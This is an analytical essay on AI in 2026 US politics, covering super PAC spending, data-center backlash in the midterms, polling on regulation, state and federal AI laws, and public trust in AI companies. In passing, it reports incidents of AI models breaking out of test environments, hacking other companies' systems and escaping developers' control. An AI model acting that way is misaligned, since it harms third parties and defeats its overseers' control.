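AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats but mostly avoided the races that could show whether the money worked. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future started with around $100 million and ended with just over $20 million. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

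A network can raise its win rate by supporting candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI networks. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Sataua gives both the spending and the result for these competitive general elections:

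| Race | Candidate supported | Network or super PAC | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | American Mission (Leading the Future) and Building the Future | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | American Mission (Leading the Future) | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7–51.5 |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Think Big (Leading the Future) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
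| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Defending Our Values (Public First) | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4–51.5 |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Defending Our Values (Public First) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3–43.7 |

Three of the four Republicans in the table lost and the only Democrat won, so party predicts these results better than a candidate's AI backers do. Five entries can't establish much, but Stan reports the same pattern across the closest races, where most Republicans lost whichever network had supported them. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but in Florida's 25th District its rival supported the winner, although Public First spent more than three times as much. If voters were rewarding support for AI safeguards, Singer should have benefited.

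### South Carolina, Ohio, Texas and Georgia

The South Carolina Senate race is the best case for the claim that AI changed an election result. Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, backed Darline Graham with the industry's largest spending on a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used this support against her in ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centers than about the cost of living. The spending may therefore have hurt Graham more than it helped.

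Graham lost by 4.4 points. Each voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so he could have closed the gap if about 2.2 percent of voters had switched to him. If only 3 percent of South Carolina voters considered data centers the top issue, as in the national polls, those voters could have decided the race on their own, but only if nearly three-quarters of them had switched from Graham to Andrews because of data centers. Voters with other top issues may also have switched for the same reason, and most of the uncertainty is about how many did.

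In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In an August memo cited by Lundry, the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The memo is better evidence than an opponent's ad because the committee had no reason to exaggerate its own candidate's problem. Exit polls reported by CBS News (2026) showed that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. He also led among young people, independents and voters who rated the economy badly, and many voters belong to more than one of these groups.

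Democrats who promised to be tough on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). All three states have many data center projects. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. In University of Houston polling, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill.

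These victories are weaker evidence because Democrats also won widely elsewhere. By November 6 they had 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, up from 215 House seats in 2024. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) calls this the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Crediting data centers with the three governorships would require showing that Democrats gained more in those states than in similar states without disputes over data centers.

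### Thirteen of the fifteen losers were "boosters"

Newsweek tried to test whether politicians' positions on AI affected election results across many races. It had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) based on votes and public statements. The day after the election, it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats were boosters and concluded that the strongest supporters of AI were the most likely to lose.

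That conclusion doesn't follow without knowing how many boosters kept their seats. If $b$ is the share of boosters among all House Republicans who faced similarly difficult races, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{lose}\mid\text{booster})}{P(\text{lose})}=\frac{P(\text{booster}\mid\text{lose})}{P(\text{booster})}=\frac{13/15}{b}$$

If 87 percent of these Republicans were boosters, then boosters lost as often as anyone else in the group. If 70 percent were, boosters lost about a quarter more often than average. That difference would be interesting, but 15 losers is a small sample. If 70 percent of the group were boosters, 13 or more of the 15 losers would be boosters about one time in eight by chance.

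Newsweek's article doesn't give the number of boosters among surviving Republicans in comparable districts, so $b$ is unknown, but it was probably high. Congressional Republicans averaged 3.64 on the data center part of the scorecard, which Newsweek labels "lean booster", while Democrats averaged 1.97. The average doesn't show how many members were above the line, and a member's overall rating also covered four other categories. Still, it suggests that many Republicans were boosters, whether or not they lost.

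NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* also found sharp differences by party, so it is hard to separate the effect of being a booster from that of being a Republican in a terrible year for the party. A better test would compare boosters and skeptics within the Republican Party, in districts with similar past results, and check whether the boosters lost more ground since 2024. It should include every race, since 15 was only the count on the day after the election.

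### What the exit polls can't separate

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in exit polls, most voters who opposed a data center in their community supported Democrats. This pattern would appear even if data centers had changed no votes, so it doesn't establish the article's conclusion that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates.

In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed data centers. If an electorate had equal numbers of each group, every Democrat and Republican voted for their own party, and independents split evenly regardless of their views on data centers, 56 percent of opponents would vote Democratic. Everyone else would vote Republican by two to one. Data centers would appear to have a large effect on votes, but the difference would arise only because Democrats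 were more likely to oppose them.

Republicans' votes are more informative. Most Republicans opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so the issue usually wasn't important enough to them to outweigh party loyalty.

The same problem affects a poll that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power, an advocacy group. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters preferred Democrats on nearly everything that year, so their lead on data centers doesn't show that the issue won them votes.

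Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst argue that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry "may have contributed" to their losses, a more cautious claim than the headline of their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Their evidence is an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent of respondents, and 52 percent of Republicans, opposed data centers in their community. This can show that Republicans had a weakness, but not how anyone voted in November.

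Reason, however, notes that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, so Democrats stood out less on the issue. Democrats in difficult districts, who would have done worse anyway, may also have used the message more.

Experiments avoid this problem. Blue Rose combined results from survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. So the right message about AI can probably persuade some voters, at least for a few minutes. But Blue Rose's example warns that AI will eliminate most jobs and then promises viewers a guaranteed job, free health care and protection from losing their home. Viewers may have responded more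 to the promises than to the warning. They also didn't see a Republican reply, as they would in a real campaign.

Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories. This is plausible, particularly in close races such as South Carolina's. But there is no good evidence that the anger decided any particular race, and Democrats would almost certainly have won the House without it.

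### Electricity bills and AI safety

Voters' preferences were much clearer when they could vote on data centers directly. Lundry counted 47 local measures in 10 states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia counted 41 measures, and restrictions won in 40. These places weren't typical, because residents often had to organize to get a measure on the ballot. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to put four rezonings to a vote, and about 80 percent of voters rejected each one, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

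Some people apparently oppose data centers because of AI, but people may also vote against them for other reasons. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harms from AI.

A Stockton University poll in New Jersey supports this interpretation. Respondents split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationwide, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. Fear of AI may explain some of the national opposition, but a dangerous AI model would be just as dangerous if it were trained in another state, so that fear can't explain why opposition is higher closer to home.

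The November results are weak evidence about whether people will vote for AI safety, because none of the local measures covered testing AI models or slowing their development, and NBC's exit poll combined "AI and data centers" in one question. Voters who oppose a local data center may not be the same people who want strict rules for frontier developers, and some may be happy with no rules for AI models.

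The closest thing to a vote on AI safety was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June. Alex Bores, a candidate and state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher rejected both sides. Voters who cared about AI safety could choose either man, so the result mostly shows that Public First's larger spending wasn't enough to elect Bores.

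## Have lawmakers and regulators followed public opinion?

Alex Bores lost his primary, but the AI safety law he co-wrote takes effect in New York on January 1, 2027. California already has a similar law. Both mostly require companies to publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents. Most Americans tell pollsters they want laws to go further and have someone other than the companies set the rules. Congress hasn't passed such a law, and the European Union has a stricter law but is delaying parts of it.

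### What do people want the government to do?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

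Mentioning China doesn't seem to make people much more supportive of rapid AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Ortutay and Sanders report that in a September 2026 Associated Press and NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

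The size of the majority for oversight depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 percent for national security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and used an opt-in panel, but it published the wording of every question. The more useful questions offered a realistic alternative. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent.

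The policies in these questions would require people to give up very little. Few voters would notice if the next AI model came out six months late. In The Argument's June poll, only 6 percent put AI in their top two issues. A politician could therefore ignore an 86 percent majority without losing many votes.

### Do people trust the government to regulate AI?

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. If that figure and the 86 percent who wanted independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll held for the same group of people, at least 53 percent would hold both views. People can want AI to be regulated and still doubt that the government will do it well.

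Fewer people, 59 percent, lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Even so, the AI Policy Institute's respondents clearly didn't prefer self-regulation. They may think that mediocre oversight is better than none. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that more adults trusted neither party on AI (39 percent) than trusted Democrats more (23 percent) or Republicans more (21 percent).

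Confidence also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which seems to explain these shifts better than anything people learned about regulators.

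In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 68 percent of adults, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats who said this may partly have been criticizing President Trump. The parties were only two to six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions, which asked about specific safeguards rather than the government's record.

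Pessimism about AI predicts support for more regulation better than party does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which covers the spring survey, reports that 83 percent of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, compared with 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. But only 22 percent of adults were that pessimistic, while 65 percent of all adults said "too little". The most pessimistic group therefore made up about $0.22 \times 0.83 / 0.65 \approx 28$ percent of the people who gave that answer, and most of the rest held less pessimistic views.

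Using AI seems to make little difference to people's answers. In the summer, 63 percent of heavy users and 71 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month said "too little", a gap that could be due to chance. There was no clear pattern by age.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger companies must publish a *safety framework* that explains how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. It must also follow that framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1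 million.

The law doesn't set a standard for models, so a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing it and sticking to it. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire outside auditors. He then asked a group of academic experts for advice, and he credited their report when he signed SB 53. Anthropic had endorsed the bill by then. Experts and companies therefore seem to have influenced the law more than voters did, although Newsom may also have wanted something to show worried Californians.

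New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed this rule, cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million and brought the text close to that of California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Hochul said the law built on California's while the federal government lagged behind.

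Both states moved in the direction most people wanted, but each final law lacked the provision closest to the independent standards in Quinnipiac's question.

### Attempts to override the states

Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president can't repeal them.

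The next attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering laws on AI development, which would presumably have included SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

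Public opinion seems to be on the Democrats' side, since only 16 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Another 50 percent would let states set their own rules until Congress passes a federal law, and 20 percent would let them do so indefinitely. The institute combines the last two groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But a supporter of the draft could combine the first two and conclude that two-thirds would accept an end to state rules once a federal law exists. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to. People mostly seem to want somebody to regulate AI, and object to removing state laws before there is a replacement.

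Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had lobbied against the ban, and they had their own powers to protect, so it would also be a mistake to credit voters with the 99–1 vote.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's main safety policy is a set of promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with the president on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 3. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

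On paper, this is closer than either state law to what people told Quinnipiac, because it includes outside auditors and minimum standards. But it is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Two weeks before the signing, dozens of advocacy groups made the same objection to earlier commitments in a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits.

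The government may have more control in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a proposal to require government approval before each release would formalize what the administration already does. But the White House could end an informal arrangement like this with a phone call, and outsiders can't easily check it.

### Three proposals in Congress

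Eleven AI bills passed a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In early December, three major proposals for frontier developers would all have created a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
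|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) and Beyer (D) | Sen. Schiff (D) | Rep. Trahan (D) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Developers need approval before releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards |
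| Status | Discussion draft | Announced December 3 | Revised bill, not passed |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the public's wish for slower development. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, by which time the models will have changed a lot.

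None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from June, and even from July, when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Obernolte hasn't signed on to the revised version. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

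Some sponsors refer to public opinion. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said Americans were "rightly concerned" about unchecked AI. But she also complained about models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" and warnings from experts. Trahan has been more explicit about voters, arguing in an article for the news site Transformer that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters are asking for. In the same series, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advised his party to answer voters' worries about AI if it wants to win in 2028.

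### Europe's law and its delays

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue for failing to meet them.

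The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards weren't ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

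When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, it cited a public consultation with 1,215 responses, about a third of them from individuals. People who answer a consultation on AI law aren't typical, so the responses are weak evidence of what Europeans in general wanted.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that public worry produced the law. In the Munich Security Index, the scores for AI risk in Germany, France and Italy were close to the American score in late 2021 and rose by 12 to 15 points over the next three years. The EU proposed a strict law when its citizens were about as worried as Americans, who got no such law, and began delaying parts of it after its citizens had become more worried. But the delayed rules mostly concern matters like hiring and credit, and the EU didn't postpone the duties for the most powerful models.

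### Voters, incidents, lobbyists or China?

American opinion about regulation hardly moved between June and December, so it can't by itself explain why a three-year freeze on state laws was a serious proposal in June and missing from all three proposals in December. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 69 percent of Americans said in April 2025 that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 74 percent said so in March 2026. Annenberg's "too little" figure also barely changed between spring and summer.

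The news did change, with the developers' disclosures in the summer, the insiders' warnings in September and the Democrats' landslide in November. Politicians may have learned from the campaign what pollsters had known for over a year. If so, voters still mattered because politicians gave more attention to what they wanted, even though that hadn't changed.

Legislators most often say that incidents and experts prompted them to act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote on September 13 that Congress must heed the warnings of experts and executives, and mentioned developers losing control of AI agents. He added that he had been hearing about the existential threat "for years", so warnings alone hadn't been enough to produce the bill he announced in December. However, stated reasons are weak evidence, because a senator worried about the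 next election would also prefer to cite experts.

Sometimes either public opinion or the recent incidents could explain what lawmakers did. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, 86 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents had agreed that there should be a guaranteed off switch, but the bill also came in the same month as the first disclosures of the incidents. In October, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). His wording suggests that he had the incidents in mind, though the same words were also common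 in the news that voters were reading.

Lobbying is better at explaining what the laws leave out. New York's act lost its strongest rule before the governor signed it, and the EU's delay gave companies much of what they had asked for. Even a company that says it wants regulation may want a mild version. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic could reply that a modest law is better than a strong bill that never passes. Transparency rules also came first for a practical reason, which is that legislators can require a company to publish its tests without knowing what a safe model looks like, but they need to know that to write a safety standard.

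Federal officials resist slowing AI development because of competition with China. They are not responding to voters, who rank that competition well below keeping AI under human control. Companies also have an interest in repeating the argument about China, so it is hard to separate from lobbying.

Public opinion probably had its largest effect in helping to prevent a federal override of state AI laws, because an unpopular proposal that needs Democratic votes is easy to block. There is much less evidence that it shaped what those laws require.

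### Why did Trump change his tone?

Trump signed the accord with AI companies fifteen days after calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters quoted him in early November, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

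Voters are one possible reason. In the poll that Labow describes, which ended the day before the signing, 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. A president facing midterm elections would want to be seen doing something. But he could just as well have been responding to the incidents, which intelligence officials had presumably explained to him in more detail than the public got.

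The voluntary accord is also consistent with what the companies wanted. Several of their leaders had asked for some kind of oversight, and the accord gave them credit for accepting it with little legal risk. Worry about China would explain the condition he attached to guardrails.

He went from dismissing the danger to accepting that it needs managing, but he opposed binding rules throughout. If voters had been the main influence, the obvious concession would have been mandatory standards, which large majorities of his own party support. A voluntary accord would make sense if he wanted to calm voters without slowing the companies down. That is a guess about his motives, and the November 19 remark doesn't settle it, because he made it to foreign leaders after the election. Memos or testimony from the weeks before September 29 would be far better evidence than any of his speeches.

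### Genetically modified crops

People who think public fear could stop AI sometimes point to genetically modified crops. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996, and they now account for more than 90 percent of the country's corn, soybeans and cotton. In Europe, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s after protests, and the EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015, national governments in the EU have been able to ban farmers from growing them, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop, a type of corn, mostly in Spain.

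Genetically modified crops spread in the United States but not in Europe, although consumers in both places feared them. The difference was whether anyone acted on that fear. European consumers were more hostile to the crops, but Pew found in 2014 that 57 percent of American adults thought genetically modified foods were generally unsafe to eat, even though most of them had been eating these foods for well over a decade.

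Europe had other reasons to act. The first shipments of modified soybeans arrived in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. It had insisted for years that beef was safe, and many Europeans had just stopped trusting officials about food. European farmers also had less to gain from the new crops than American farmers, who planted far more corn and soybeans, and some benefited from rules that kept out American competitors. With only two cases and this many differences between them, nobody can calculate how much of the outcome was due to fear.

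Public fear didn't keep all genetically modified crops out of Europe. The EU still imports millions of tons of modified soy each year for animal feed, because farmers need it and shoppers never see it on a label. Fear also affected what was sold in America. In 2004 Monsanto gave up on a modified wheat that was nearly ready to sell, largely because American and Canadian farmers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their grain.

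AI developers are exposed to foreign customers in the same way, but their product is much harder to avoid. A shopper in 1999 could buy a different brand of tomato paste, and a supermarket could promise to stock only other brands. Refusing to use an AI model doesn't protect someone who fears it will escape human control, so people with that fear have to rely on governments much more than people worried about food did.

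## What does public distrust cost companies?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 45 percent said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29 percent "not so much", 21 percent some and 3 percent a lot. But Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). With growth that large, any sales Anthropic lost to distrust would not be visible in its revenue.

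Distrust could also hurt a company if good engineers turn down its job offers or investors pay less for its shares. The harm probably depends on whether people distrust one company or the whole industry, since people who distrust the whole industry can't switch to a competitor they trust.

### Which companies do people distrust?

Quinnipiac asked about the companies that make AI, while Gallup and Bentley University ask about businesses in general, most of which only use it. In 2026, 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but a little higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust rose from 29 to 41 percent. Republicans trust businesses more than other political groups do, but their trust also fell, from 41 to 35 percent.

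Neither result shows whether AI companies are worse off than other companies, because many Americans distrust big business of every kind. GlobeScan's survey is more useful because it asked over 30,000 people in 33 countries and territories to rate different types of company. In the US and the UK, technology companies ranked near the top and AI companies much lower. AI companies ranked relatively high in China and Kenya.

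A high rank doesn't necessarily mean people trust AI companies, since they may just think worse of banks and mining companies. GlobeScan also interviewed people online, which leaves out many Kenyans. Still, Americans and Britons apparently think well of technology companies but not of AI companies. This could give Google an advantage over OpenAI, since people may think of Google as a technology company, while OpenAI is known only for AI.

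Americans also distinguish between AI companies. Every year the news site Axios and the Harris Poll rank the reputations of 100 highly visible companies. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. The chip designer Nvidia came fourth, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026). If distrust of the industry determined each company's reputation, the three would presumably rank closer together.

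The ranking covers only companies that people have heard of. Harris chose them by asking 6,226 Americans in December 2025 which companies came to mind, according to Axios (2026). A less famous developer could have a much worse reputation, or none.

OpenAI's reputation has also become partisan. In 2024 its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was 1 point, even though President Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company" that February. The Washington Times (2026) notes that Harris ranked Anthropic for the first time in 2026, so we can't compare it with an earlier score to see whether the dispute with the president helped or hurt its reputation.

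A bad reputation may not last. The Harris Poll found that the companies whose reputations improved most in 2026, including Tesla and the insurer UnitedHealth Group, had recently faced a backlash.

### Do people use AI they don't trust?

Many people use products from companies whose leaders they distrust. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6 percent of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Suppose these internet users have the same views as the adults in Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of whom had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Then at least

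$$36.6 + 74 - 100 \approx 11\%$$

of them use ChatGPT and distrust the leaders. That is about three in ten ChatGPT users, and it is a minimum, because it assumes that everyone who doesn't distrust the leaders uses ChatGPT. The true share is probably much higher.

Distrust may still affect use. A man might ask a chatbot for recipes every day but refuse to show it his bank statements, and he would still count as a user. Total use could also have grown faster if people had trusted the companies more. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see whether those who lose trust then use AI less, or for fewer things.

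Anthropic earns more from businesses than from consumers, and businesses' complaints in 2026 were often about money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40 percent of nearly 1,000 companies reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on its model, Claude. A company could cancel its subscription for this reason and still trust Anthropic.

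### The ChatGPT boycott

The best evidence that distrust of one company can change customers' behavior comes from a weekend in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On Friday, February 27, it lost its Pentagon contract, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The next day OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and people on social media called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

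Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the app research company Sensor Tower. These are the changes in the US from one day to the next:

| | Friday, Feb. 27 | Saturday, Feb. 28 | Sunday, Mar. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

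The most widely reported number was a 295 percent rise from Friday to Saturday in the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app. That is about four times as many deletions, but few people delete any given app on a normal day. If 0.1 percent of users normally did, about 0.4 percent did on that Saturday.

The number of daily ChatGPT users is a better measure of the damage, and it was only 2 percent lower than a week earlier. So most of the 13 percent fall on Saturday was probably the usual weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school.

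Claude grew quickly that same weekend. Its downloads roughly doubled in two days, its subscription revenue rose by 60 percent, and its daily users increased by about 27 percent over three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if the ratio was similar in the US, Claude's gain in daily users equaled less than half of 1 percent of ChatGPT's users.

Some of these new users would probably have come anyway. Claude was already rising in Apple's US store before the dispute peaked, from the 124th most popular app on January 28 to somewhere in the twenties by February 22, judging by Lee's figures for the later date. Anthropic had also just made it easier for people to move another chatbot's memories to Claude. The web analytics company Similarweb cautioned that politics might not be the only cause of the surge, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI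 defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026).

The boycott doesn't seem to have hurt AI companies as a group. US downloads of Google's Gemini also rose, by 9 percent compared with a usual daily increase of about 2 percent. People angry with OpenAI mostly seem to have wanted a different chatbot, whereas buyers gave up competing brands too when Switzerland recalled contaminated cheese. The boycotters were protesting against a military contract, so their behavior is weak evidence of what people would do if they became more afraid of extinction or job loss.

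Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) said the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear. Three months later, Emarketer still expected only 5.4 percent of US internet users to use Claude that year, about a seventh of its forecast for ChatGPT.

### Did the dispute scare off business customers?

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court with mixed results. The company later warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

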